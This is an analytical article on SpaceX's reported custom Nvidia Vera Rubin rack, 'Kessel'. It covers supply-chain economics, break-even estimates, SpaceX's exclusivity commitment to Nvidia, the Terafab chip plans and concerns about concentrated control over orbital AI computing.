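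Companies such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro then build the full rack. They install the trays in a cabinet, add power and cooling equipment, and test the whole machine. Nvidia (2026) said in May that its partners were producing Vera Rubin hardware in more than 350 factories across 30 countries.

At the data center, technicians connect the rack to power, coolant and the network. Tom's Hardware reported from an Nvidia engineering lab that the company has standardized this stage too, including the shipping specifications. Each tray connects to the cooling pipes automatically when it slides in, so technicians only have to join the main pipes.

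### How Nvidia narrowed its customers' choices

Large cloud companies used to customize much of the compute tray. In the previous generation, many installed their own network cards, storage, power converters and management electronics, so the front half differed greatly from one customer to the next.

According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia lets Vera Rubin customers replace only three kinds of module: the power module, the management electronics and BlueField-4, a processor that handles the tray's connection to the rest of the data center. Any replacement has to match the dimensions of Nvidia's original, so cloud companies are redesigning their own network hardware to fit.

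In return, customers get a tray that manufacturers can build faster and with fewer faults. But a fixed design can be awkward for a company with unusual buildings or power systems. The tray accepts only 50-volt power, for example, so a data center that distributes power at 800 volts still needs converters in every rack. At 50 volts, a rack drawing 220 kilowatts needs 4,400 amperes, and the copper bar that carries this current needs its own liquid cooling.

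### What SpaceX would buy from Nvidia

According to IT之家's report on the SemiAnalysis post, SpaceX would skip Nvidia's L6 compute board and buy the packaged chips directly. *绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, lists the Nvidia parts as GPUs, CPUs, switches and networking components. SpaceX would choose its own suppliers for the circuit boards, connectors, power equipment and cooling.

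Kessel would therefore have the usual number of trays, but SpaceX would control the boards inside them:

| Stage | Standard Vera Rubin rack | Kessel, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged chips | Nvidia designs and supplies them | Nvidia sells them to SpaceX |
| Boards (L6) | Nvidia designs them; Wistron and Foxconn assemble them | SpaceX controls the design and picks the manufacturers |
| Trays (L10) | Nvidia sets the design; mainly Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble them | SpaceX chooses the remaining parts; assembler unknown |
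| Full rack (L11) | System builders assemble and test it | SpaceX is responsible for design and testing; assembler unknown |
| Installation | System builder and data center operator | SpaceX (inferred) |

Designing its own tray boards would also help SpaceX with the midplane. Signals lose strength in both, so SpaceX could use better tray boards to make up for losses in the midplane. It could also place the connectors to suit the midplane, whereas with Nvidia's standard boards it would have to plan the midplane around fixed connectors.

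SpaceX may not be doing all this engineering alone. If Kessel and Kyber Galaxy share a design, Nvidia's engineers probably worked on the boards too. In that case, SpaceX would be independent mostly in choosing and paying its suppliers.

### What SpaceX could gain

Nvidia can add a markup to other companies' parts when it sells them on a finished board, and SpaceX could avoid that markup by buying the parts itself. Nvidia doesn't publish its board markup, but Chu and colleagues note that it charges considerably more than other suppliers for optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light for the cables between racks. They expected xAI to use copper cables instead of most of these transceivers in its Vera Rubin clusters, so Musk's engineers were already choosing their own parts outside the rack.

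Nvidia could recover some of the lost markup, though, by charging more for the bare packages, since no other company sells Rubin GPUs. SpaceX's saving depends on a price that neither company has disclosed.

SpaceX would also gain a wider choice of suppliers. Nvidia keeps an approved vendor list of companies whose parts can go into its boards, and 格隆汇 expects SpaceX to replace that list with its own. SpaceX could then make suppliers compete on price, or switch suppliers when one ran short. It could also approve a material that works well in a vacuum without waiting for Nvidia to test it.

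For satellites, the freedom to change the design may be worth more than cheaper parts. Each standard compute tray has eight network chips for connecting to other racks, or 144 per rack. A satellite with a single rack has no neighboring racks to connect to at the speed these chips provide, so SpaceX could leave out most of them to save weight and power. It could also design trays that accept more than 50 volts, though electrical arcing in orbit limits how high the voltage can go.

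A lighter rack costs less to launch. If Nvidia and SpaceX meet their target, Kyber Galaxy will weigh about a ton less than the ground rack. At Forethought's launch prices of $100 to $250 per kilogram, this would save $100,000 to $250,000 per satellite. But SpaceX would save as much with any rack that met the weight target, including one it built itself with Nvidia's boards.

### What SpaceX would have to take on

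In exchange, SpaceX would become responsible for the design, testing, manufacturing quality and supply chain, as ServerNews pointed out. The compute board alone would be hard to develop. It has to deliver thousands of amperes to each GPU without disturbing the high-speed signals nearby, and some details of its cooling are easy to get wrong. For example, the liquid metal that carries heat from the GPU to the copper cold plate would corrode the plate if it didn't have a gold coating. Nvidia has already solved such problems for its own board. SpaceX would need either Nvidia's help or enough time to solve them itself.

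SpaceX would then have to validate the design by running boards, trays and complete racks under heavy load and in different conditions until rare faults appear. Each rack has 36 compute boards, so if SpaceX missed a fault and built 500 racks, it could have 18,000 boards to repair.

SpaceX would also pay for rejected parts, including midplanes, which are especially hard to make. A faulty board can cost even more if it damages the chips on it. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the price of the previous generation's rack at about $5 million, based on purchase orders. Chu and colleagues estimate that Vera Rubin's capital cost per GPU is about 45% higher, which suggests roughly $7 million a rack, or $100,000 for each GPU and its share of the other hardware. If SpaceX's boards ruined one more GPU per rack than Nvidia's, the loss could cancel much of a $100,000 saving.

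Disputes over liability would be harder to settle. Nvidia can't blame another company's board design when a GPU fails on its own board, but in a Kessel rack it could argue that SpaceX's power converters or cooling had damaged the chip. 财联社 notes that SpaceX would take on the integration risk that Nvidia now carries, meaning the risk that parts which work separately fail together. Nobody could inspect a failed part in orbit, so the companies would have to settle the dispute from transmitted data.

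SpaceX could also pay more for memory, because Nvidia buys the modules for Vera CPUs itself, in bulk. In February, Chu and colleagues assumed that Nvidia paid $6.77 per gigabyte, compared with a market contract price of $10.63. A full rack has about 37,000 to 55,000 gigabytes of this memory, so at the market price SpaceX would pay $140,000 to $210,000 more per rack. It is unclear who would supply this memory for Kessel. SpaceX might negotiate a discount or keep buying the memory through Nvidia.

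Delays could be the largest cost on the ground. SpaceX also rents out computing capacity, and SemiAnalysis expects it to charge $30 million to $50 million per megawatt per year, which is at the top of the industry. At those prices, a rack drawing about 200 kilowatts would earn $16,000 to $27,000 a day, so four to six idle days caused by a problem with the custom design would lose SpaceX $100,000 in revenue. At lower prices, it would take a longer delay to lose that much, but Nvidia's standard rack would still have the advantage of a proven production line.

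### When the design would pay for itself

A custom rack costs a lot to design and saves a little on each unit. The number of racks SpaceX must build to break even is the design cost divided by the saving per rack, net of extra costs such as rejected boards.

**Illustrative example:** suppose the design costs $200 million and saves $100,000 a rack. SpaceX would break even after 2,000 racks. Neither number is an estimate of Kessel's actual costs, and the result changes considerably with other assumptions:

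| Design cost | Racks needed if each saves $50,000 | If each saves $100,000 | If each saves $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| $200 million | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| $500 million | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

A fleet with one gigawatt of computing would need about 6,700 satellites at 150 kilowatts each, the peak power that Tom's Hardware reported for AI1. With one rack per satellite, SpaceX would break even before building a third of the fleet. Over the whole fleet, it would save about $670 million, or $470 million after the design cost.

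That is about 1% of what Forethought expects a gigawatt of orbital data centers to cost over five years. The savings from cheaper purchasing could therefore pay for Kessel's design, but they couldn't close the cost gap with data centers on the ground.

SpaceX might take years to reach 2,000 racks on satellites alone, because it doesn't plan to launch the first one until late 2027. On the ground, it could fill 2,000 racks in about 11 weeks at the pace of 660,000 GPUs a year that SpaceXAI planned for 2026. But SpaceX will have to order many of the racks for its 2027 sites before a new midplane is ready for mass production. It may also build less than it plans. Morgan Stanley expects shortages of chips, power and financing to limit it to slightly more than 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, instead of 13, according to 格隆汇.

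SpaceX would also have limited time to recover its costs, since a board for Rubin GPUs may not fit the next generation. It could probably reuse more of the frame, cooling and power equipment. Nvidia kept the same basic rack when it moved from Blackwell to Rubin but replaced the compute board.

The calculation works only if each rack is cheaper. If SpaceX saved $100,000 on boards and connectors but paid $140,000 more for memory, it would lose $40,000 on every rack, and building more racks would increase the total loss.

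### What Nvidia would lose and keep

Nvidia would still sell the GPUs, CPUs, switch chips and networking parts for each Kessel rack, and SpaceX would still need Nvidia's software to run them. As 财联社 points out, the amount of Nvidia silicon in each system wouldn't change.

Nvidia would lose the board sales and some of its influence over suppliers. It gets low prices and early access to scarce parts partly because it orders for nearly all its customers at once. SpaceX alone probably couldn't weaken that influence much, but several large customers might if they began buying their own parts.

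The effect on profit may be smaller than on revenue, because Nvidia probably earns a higher margin on its own chips than on the memory and connectors it buys and resells. It would also have fewer boards to test and support, but less control over quality. Customers who rented computing on an unreliable Kessel rack might blame the GPUs.

### Earlier custom racks at Meta and Amazon

格隆汇 wrote that few companies other than the largest cloud companies had previously tried buying Nvidia's chips without the finished rack. Meta and Amazon have both modified Nvidia racks, for different reasons.

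Meta's version of the GB200 NVL72, the first Blackwell rack, is called Catalina. Nvidia's standard layout has 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. Meta's slides for the chip conference Hot Chips (2025) show two CPUs but only two GPUs in each tray, so Catalina needs 36 trays in two racks to reach 72 GPUs and has twice as many CPUs as Nvidia's version. Four more racks hold cooling equipment.

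Catalina therefore takes up six racks instead of one, but Meta can install it in buildings without liquid cooling because the extra racks use air to cool the liquid that circulates through the computers. Wccftech's *Meta’s Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA’s Blackwell GB200 NVL72* also credits Meta with a high-power version of its own open rack and a controller that manages the rack and protects it from faults.

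Amazon designed its own cooling unit for the same generation. TechRadar reported that the unit fits Amazon's existing racks and buildings, so the company doesn't have to design a data center around Nvidia's rack. Amazon also uses its own network cards, called Nitro. According to a ServerNews headline, Amazon's version of the GB300 rack gives up compactness to reduce dependence on Nvidia. Chu and colleagues report that Amazon also has a version of the Vera Rubin rack with its own network cards, despite Nvidia's tighter rules.

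Amazon goes further by using its own AI processor, Trainium. In an article on Trainium3, SemiAnalysis jokingly called the system "Amazon Basics GB200" and said that Amazon manages the supply chain itself and buys components from several vendors. SpaceX would do much the same with Kessel, but with Nvidia's processors.

### Nvidia's open rack designs

Nvidia already lets other companies build many of the parts around its chips. MGX is its set of modular specifications for racks and trays. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a presentation by an Nvidia engineer, lists MGX's features, including interchangeable modules at the front of the tray and cable connectors that join automatically at the back. In 2024 Nvidia gave its GB200 rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an organization that companies use to share data center hardware designs.

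Nvidia did the same for key parts of the Vera Rubin rack and compute tray in October 2026, according to *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026). The new version, MGX 1.2, also covers cooling connections and standardized power equipment. Nvidia wants to help more factories build compatible racks because it sees manufacturing and installation speed as the industry's main bottleneck.

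With these specifications, a manufacturer can make a cabinet or a cooling pipe that fits Nvidia's hardware. Customers can also make small changes to the network and management modules, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL*. But anyone designing a new compute board still needs Nvidia to sell them the packaged chips.

SpaceX could use MGX parts for much of Kessel's frame, power and cooling. The compute board and NVLink wiring, which Nvidia normally controls, would differ from MGX. Meta and Amazon changed their racks mainly to suit existing buildings and networks. Kessel would be more unusual because SpaceX would also change how signals travel between the GPUs.

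The purchasing model is less new. Tom's Hardware contrasts Nvidia's plan to sell finished trays with letting cloud companies and manufacturers build their own motherboards and cooling. Starting with GB200, Nvidia supplied a complete compute board. SpaceX would partly return to the older division of labor, but with a board that is much harder to design.

### Whether flexibility could help Nvidia

Nvidia might benefit from selling chips on these terms. ServerNews, following Tom's Hardware, argues that other large customers could also build their own systems around Nvidia's technology, which would spread it more widely while cloud companies increasingly use their own chips. If a company objects mainly to the fixed rack, Nvidia could keep it as a customer by giving up the board sales and still selling it the more valuable chips.

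Nvidia's dealings with Amazon show that it is willing to make such compromises. Amazon is designing its next processor, Trainium4, to work with NVLink and MGX racks, according to Nvidia. StorageReview reported that the companies also plan to combine Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in a shared rack design. Amazon can therefore use its own processor and still buy Nvidia's connections and rack parts. It has also agreed to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028.

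This doesn't prove that flexibility caused the large order, since Amazon also needs Nvidia GPUs for cloud customers who ask for them, and it hasn't given up its own chips. Nvidia tells cloud companies that its rack parts cost less and are ready sooner than parts they source themselves, which is the opposite of the case for Kessel. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but SpaceX would have to disprove it for Kessel to make financial sense.

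Flexibility could also make it easier for a customer to leave Nvidia. A company that buys finished racks has little experience building its own. By designing Kessel, SpaceX would learn how to power and cool dense processors and build relationships with board and connector makers. Much of that would be useful for a rack that uses another company's chips or the ones SpaceX plans to make itself.

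## What SpaceX and Nvidia need from each other

Kessel would let SpaceX choose who makes its circuit boards and cooling parts, but every rack would still hold 72 Nvidia GPUs. Three months before the Kessel report, SpaceX had said it would build its AI computers only with Nvidia's processors. Nvidia hasn't publicly made a matching commitment, and it plans to offer the orbital design to other space companies, some of which compete with SpaceX.

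### From any chip vendor to Nvidia alone

When Musk presented AI1 in June, SpaceX hadn't tied the satellite to one chip company. Billionaires.Africa (2026) described its computing suppliers as interchangeable. StreamingMeme's *SpaceX details AI1 orbital data centers, supporting Nvidia and Google chips* (2026), a summary of a trade press article, named Nvidia's GB300 and Google's TPU, an AI processor, as the two options. But Musk was already seeking a closer partnership with Nvidia. Soon after SpaceX's shares began trading, he pledged to take it "to the next level", according to Wccftech's *Trillionaire Elon Musk Wants To Take His Partnership With NVIDIA*.

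On SpaceX's 4 August earnings call, Musk said "we've decided to build exclusively on NVIDIA" (SpaceX, 2026). His one stated reason was that he considered Vera Rubin the best AI computer available. SpaceX's post on X that day about the AI1 payload, which Leong reproduces, doesn't mention exclusivity.

On 24 August, Nvidia announced that SpaceXAI would also use Vera CPUs to run AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Between requests to the model, an agent may run code, search files or process data, and CPUs do most of that work. Nvidia claims that Vera completes such tasks up to 1.8 times as fast as x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make. SpaceX chose Nvidia's CPUs even though it could have bought from other established suppliers.

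The August decision changed little for data centers on the ground. Shilov considers it close to a formality there, because xAI had always trained Grok on Nvidia GPUs and no credible evidence shows that it used a competitor's chips in production. But SpaceX did give up an option for its orbital hardware that it had advertised two months earlier.

SpaceX still describes itself as "AI chip vendor agnostic" on its Starmind page, which is compatible with buying only Nvidia's chips. The satellite provides power, cooling and a data link, which another company's computer could use if it fit. SpaceX can keep that option open and use it as leverage when it negotiates prices with Nvidia. A Motley Fool article that Cbonds reposted in August instead took the description as a sign that the decision to use Nvidia's chips was recent.

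### What "exclusive" covers

Musk announced the decision while describing SpaceX's data centers and then turned to Starmind, so the decision seems to cover new AI computers on the ground and in orbit. He gave no end date and mentioned no contract, minimum order, price or penalty. SpaceX could reverse the decision unless it has signed a private agreement with stricter terms.

As far as outsiders can tell, the commitment binds only SpaceX. Nvidia didn't mention exclusivity in its August announcement, and in December it invited other space companies to use the orbital design.

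SpaceX probably hopes to get a supply of GPUs in return. Musk told an analyst that "our understanding with NVIDIA" was that SpaceX would receive "a very significant percent" of its GPUs in 2027. He gave no number, and Nvidia doesn't appear to have confirmed the understanding.

Supply matters so much because Musk expected SpaceX's computing to grow from just over 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to nearer 10 than 5 a year later. By a rough calculation, growing from 2 to 8 gigawatts would take about 30,000 racks at 200 kilowatts each, or nearly 2.2 million GPUs. At roughly $7 million each, the racks would cost about $210 billion. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter, so it would have to spend at more than triple that rate for a year.

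Musk also said SpaceX would build more power and cooling capacity than its GPUs needed, because the GPUs cost far more than that capacity. If that works, the number of GPUs Nvidia delivers will determine how fast SpaceX can grow. An early place in Nvidia's queue could then be worth more to SpaceX than a lower price from another chip company.

### The layers SpaceX owns and the ones it buys

Vertical integration means one company owns successive stages of production instead of buying from suppliers. The owner keeps the profit a supplier would have made and can design the stages to fit together. It also has to pay for the factories, keep them busy, and use its own product even if another company makes a better one.

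SpaceX is unusually integrated, but it has a large gap in the middle:

| Layer | SpaceX's position |
|---|---|
| Launch | Owns the Falcon rockets and is testing Starship |
| Satellites | Designs and builds them |
| Laser links | Owns them, along with the Starlink network that carries results to the ground |
| Racks | Is designing one with Nvidia; reportedly wants to choose many of the parts |
| GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches | Buys them from Nvidia |
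| GPU software | Relies on Nvidia's CUDA |
| Chip production | Plans to start it with Tesla |
| AI models | Develops Grok |

The three Nvidia layers are hard to replace separately. NVLink is Nvidia's own technology, so a rack of another company's GPUs would also need different connections. Developers have written much of their AI software for CUDA and would have to adapt and retest it on other hardware.

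The computing hardware SpaceX has to buy is also expensive. Forethought assumes it costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt, on the ground or in orbit. That is 53% of Forethought's estimated five-year cost of an orbital data center at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, 73% at $100 and 84% at $50. Not all of this money would go to Nvidia, but as SpaceX makes its rockets and satellites cheaper, the hardware it has to buy becomes a larger share of the remaining cost.

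SpaceX's customers give it another reason to stay with Nvidia. Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reports that the company's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, passing Starlink's. Much of SpaceX's AI business is renting computers to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok. Musk expects SpaceX to use only about 10% of its computing to train Grok. The company's stock of Nvidia GPUs is a big draw for these customers, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026).

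A chip designed by SpaceX would also have to attract customers. Morningstar's *SpaceX Earnings* suggests that a long-term exclusive arrangement could show that SpaceX wants to keep renting out chips the industry already understands.

### Terafab

SpaceX plans to fill the gap with Terafab, a chip factory it intends to build with Tesla. Wccftech also names Intel as a participant. On its Starmind page, SpaceX says the factory will produce advanced AI chips "at scale", but gives no opening date, output or chip design.

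SpaceX's plan to design and manufacture its own chips is more ambitious than Nvidia's approach, which is to design processors and hire other companies to make them. SpaceX would need a competitive chip design, a factory that could make the chip with few defects, and software that developers were willing to use. If it had only the design, it would still have to compete with Nvidia for production capacity at other companies' factories.

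It isn't clear how the exclusive commitment affects this plan. Taken literally, building "exclusively on NVIDIA" rules out SpaceX's own chips too. Morningstar wasn't sure whether the announcement meant SpaceX was retreating from those chips. On the August call, a Citigroup analyst asked about the money needed for "extreme vertical integration like Terafab". SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, replied with general remarks on capital spending, and neither he nor Musk mentioned the factory.

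SpaceX doesn't seem to have canceled Terafab. In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues raised the possibility of a data center there, which suggests that the site was still part of SpaceX's plans but doesn't show whether the company has made progress on chips. The simplest explanation is that a new chip factory takes years to build and bring to full production, so SpaceX can buy only from Nvidia now and still hope to use its own processors later.

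Even a successful processor might not end the shortage. Musk said on the same call that memory was currently the limiting factor for AI, with output growing by about 20% a year and demand by about 200%. If supply and demand started equal, memory makers could meet only 40% of demand after a year at those rates. SpaceX's own GPUs would need fast memory, as Nvidia's do, so either Terafab would have to make memory as well or SpaceX would have to compete for it.

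### The hold-up problem

A company that designs its products around one supplier can lose bargaining power, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a parts maker builds a factory that can produce car bodies for only one carmaker. The parts maker could refuse a bad offer before building the factory, but afterward the carmaker can demand a lower price because the factory is worth little to anyone else. A contract helps, but it can't cover every future dispute. Companies that expect hold-up may invest less, insist on long contracts, or make the part themselves. Avoiding hold-up is one of the main reasons for vertical integration.

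SpaceX is making some investments that would be of little use with another company's GPUs. The Kessel midplane would carry NVLink signals, and the compute boards would fit Rubin packages. The rockets, solar panels and radiators would keep most of their value, since any processor in orbit needs launch, power and cooling.

The cost of switching suppliers roughly indicates how far Nvidia could raise its prices before SpaceX left. The table uses the earlier illustrative figures of $200 million for a rack design and 2,000 racks, and assumes that switching would delay the racks by six months. Musk guessed in August that Rubin GPUs would earn $30 to $50 per watt, in line with what SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to charge each year.

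| Cost of switching | Per rack | Share of a $7 million rack |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the $200 million design | $0.1 million | 1% |
| Six months without revenue, at $30 per watt a year | $3 million | 43% |
| Six months without revenue, at $50 per watt a year | $5 million | 71% |

The delay would cost 30 to 50 times as much as the new design. SpaceX would save some operating costs during the delay, but not enough to change the result. Nvidia's power over SpaceX therefore comes mainly from the shortage of good GPUs, and it would be nearly as great if SpaceX bought only standard racks. Kessel slightly increases SpaceX's dependence because its design works only with Nvidia's chips.

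Johnsen said new computing hardware was paying for itself in less than a year, which helps explain why SpaceX accepted its dependence on Nvidia. While that lasts, SpaceX earns more by getting GPUs early than by holding out for a better price. If rental prices fell, the racks would take longer to pay off, and SpaceX would care more about Nvidia's margin.

Nvidia couldn't take back or disable GPUs it had already sold without destroying its customers' trust, so its leverage is over future orders, technical support and software. SpaceX will have to negotiate again for each generation of chips. Its best protection is the size of its orders. Terafab could also help, but only if Nvidia believes the factory will produce a usable chip.

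Nvidia also depends on SpaceX, though less than SpaceX depends on Nvidia. Its engineers are adapting hardware to radiation, vacuum and launch vibration, and much of that work has no value on the ground. If Starship is late or SpaceX changes its plans, Nvidia may have no other way to put 72-GPU racks into orbit in large numbers. But it can sell the GPUs to other customers while they are scarce. Nvidia would be at greater risk if it reserved a large share of its output for SpaceX and the shortage ended before SpaceX could pay.

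SpaceX also receives money from companies close to Nvidia. Reflection, an AI startup backed by Nvidia, agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month through 2029 for GB300 chips and other hardware, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). After an initial ramp-up, the payments could total about $6 billion. The deal gives SpaceX a reason to buy more Nvidia hardware and Nvidia another large cloud company that rents out its chips. Google and Amazon also rent out Nvidia chips, but they promote their own processors too.

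If Nvidia is helping to develop a midplane for 72 GPUs, it may also gain engineering experience before it ships the larger Kyber rack. Neither company has described this as a purpose of the partnership.

### Nvidia's other customers in space

Nvidia intends the reference architecture from its work with SpaceX for "partners across the space ecosystem", and Ian Buck mentioned space companies, researchers and startups as likely users. SpaceX is therefore helping to develop a system that its competitors may be able to buy or build.

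Several of Nvidia's space customers have businesses that overlap with SpaceX's. Starcloud, Sophia Space and Aetherflux would compete with Starmind, and Kepler's data relay overlaps with Starlink's laser links. Firefly Aerospace, which Nvidia listed as a partner in November, also sells rocket launches.

Many of them also need SpaceX. Starcloud, for example, launched its H100 on a Falcon 9. Musk said in August that the rest of the world puts only about 300 tons a year into orbit, compared with SpaceX's 2,500. Most of SpaceX's total is its own Starlink satellites, so the comparison overstates SpaceX's share of the launches that other companies buy. But it still shows how little capacity competitors could find elsewhere to launch thousands of heavy satellites.

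On the same call, Musk said SpaceX launches competing satellite networks for "the same price we charge everyone". That describes current practice and isn't a binding promise. Competitors are also still at a disadvantage, because SpaceX pays only its own costs to launch its own satellites.

Forethought puts today's launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram and estimates that launching on a Starship flown ten times would cost SpaceX about $93 per kilogram. If SpaceX kept charging customers today's price, a competitor would pay $3 million to launch a two-ton satellite, while SpaceX would spend less than $200,000 to launch its own. The difference of about $2.8 million is 40% of the estimated price of a rack. SpaceX might well cut its prices to fill more rockets, but no competitor can yet force it to.

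SpaceX could also favor its own satellites without changing the launch price, by giving them the earliest flights. Musk didn't say how SpaceX would divide scarce Starship launches between Starmind and its competitors.

Nvidia has good reason to want more than one customer in orbit, because SpaceX could press it for lower prices or special designs if it were the only buyer. With a reference architecture, Nvidia can spread the engineering cost over several customers and keep selling orbital hardware if SpaceX later switches to its own chips. The smaller NVL4-class version would suit most of these customers.

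It is less obvious why SpaceX would agree to share the design. It may have had no choice, or it may have traded the design for GPU supply. It could also profit, because every orbital data center needs launches and cheap, standard racks would increase demand for SpaceX's rockets. Cheap launches would also increase demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia hasn't said which parts of the joint work will go into the published design, so SpaceX may be able to keep its satellite, radiators and assembly methods to itself.

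### Four explanations for Kessel

SpaceX could want its own rack for several reasons, and more than one may be true.

Kessel could reduce what SpaceX pays in Nvidia's markup on other companies' parts, but SpaceX would still depend on Nvidia's processors. IT之家 and 格隆汇 both used a phrase meaning "de-Nvidia-ization" in their headlines about Kessel. The reported purchasing plan partly supports that description, since SpaceX would replace Nvidia's boards and its list of approved suppliers. Terafab also shows that SpaceX doesn't want to rely on outside chipmakers forever. But Tom's Hardware, in its article on the SemiAnalysis report, wrote that SpaceX would go on buying Nvidia hardware directly. SpaceX had also declared itself exclusive to Nvidia three months earlier and then added Vera CPUs. A company trying to leave Nvidia would be unlikely to design an 84-layer board for NVLink.

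Kessel may instead be ordinary customization by a very large buyer. Meta and Amazon changed their Nvidia racks and remained major customers, and SpaceX buys enough GPUs to justify its own design. On the August call, Musk said the simplified rack would also cost less and work better on the ground, which is a normal reason to customize. Morningstar had expected something similar, but assumed Nvidia would make moderate changes for SpaceX. The reported changes are much larger than that, and larger than those Meta and Amazon made.

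Changes that deep support the case for joint development, because Nvidia knows NVLink best. Both companies have also described their orbital work as a partnership since August, and Kessel is most likely the design behind Kyber Galaxy. The main evidence against joint development is that SemiAnalysis credits SpaceX with the rack and says SpaceX is buying many of the parts. This doesn't rule out a partnership, because two companies can design a machine together and still buy its parts separately. The companies' public praise for each other is weak evidence either way, since SpaceX wants GPUs and Nvidia wants a famous customer.

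Finally, SpaceX could be using Kessel as practice for its own chips, since much of what it learned about building racks would carry over to a Terafab processor. On the Starmind page, SpaceX links its chip plans to a modular design that can take new processors over time. But nobody at SpaceX seems to have described Kessel as preparation, and the midplane would fit only a chip that used NVLink or something very similar. Amazon plans to connect its own Trainium4 processor through NVLink, so SpaceX could do the same, but it would still depend on Nvidia for the connection.

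The evidence best supports joint development, at least for the orbital rack. Ordinary customization is the most likely reason for a ground version, since SpaceX could save money across thousands of racks. The experience would be useful for Terafab whether or not SpaceX planned it that way. The evidence is weakest for a deliberate move away from Nvidia, because every public decision since August has tied SpaceX more closely to it.

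### One company with cheap launches and its own AI models

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, wrote in May that cheap computing in orbit probably depends on SpaceX alone. SpaceX also owns a company that develops some of the most capable AI models. If much of the world's AI computing moved to orbit, SpaceX could control the transport its AI competitors needed while competing with their models. Forethought warns that this could concentrate power.

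The concern depends on how long SpaceX keeps its lead. Forethought estimates that other rocket companies are three to five years behind on the main milestones. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons to low orbit, compared with 150 to 200 for Starship, and the company has shelved work on a reusable upper stage. China doesn't expect to fly its Long March 9 before 2030. In that time, SpaceX could prove that its satellites work, build up suppliers and secure the best orbits. Forethought argues that these advantages could last long after others had comparable rockets, and that SpaceX might therefore accept early losses.

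Putting data centers in orbit could add to the problem. National and local rules apply to data centers on the ground, but Forethought notes that AI developers might exploit legal uncertainty about computers in space.

The strongest reply is that control over launches won't give SpaceX control over AI, because orbit will remain a small part of AI computing for years and a competitor whose hardware SpaceX refused to launch could build on Earth. Forethought doesn't expect orbital data centers to matter much before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts during 2031, compared with forecasts of perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030.

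Regulation also limits the pace. As of May, US approvals allowed 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought equates to about half a gigawatt of computing. With 150 tons on each flight and AI1's target of 70 kilowatts per ton, the same launches could carry about 1.5 gigawatts, which is still little compared with computing capacity on the ground.

This reply is convincing for the next few years but weaker for the 2030s. In Forethought's fast scenario, as much as 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030, and Forethought considers it credible that space could host most new AI computing during the decade. Musk said in August that SpaceX had solved Starship's heat shield problem, which he had earlier called the biggest one remaining, but SpaceX had yet to catch and reuse the upper stage. Governments would have little time to respond if they waited until orbital computing was important,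 because SpaceX could build lasting advantages while the market was still small.

SpaceX already has some of this power on the ground, since it rents computers to companies whose models compete with Grok. In July, it signed six-month contracts worth $6.7 billion. Short contracts let SpaceX raise its prices often, and a customer that has built its service around those computers faces a hold-up problem of its own.

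Nvidia is one of the main checks on SpaceX. Forethought expects that chips may limit orbital computing once launches are cheap, and Nvidia sells its GPUs to nearly every large AI company. As long as SpaceX has to buy from the same supplier as its competitors, it can't monopolize AI computing through launches alone. If Terafab produced competitive processors in large numbers, that check would weaken, and SpaceX would own every major layer from the chip to the model.
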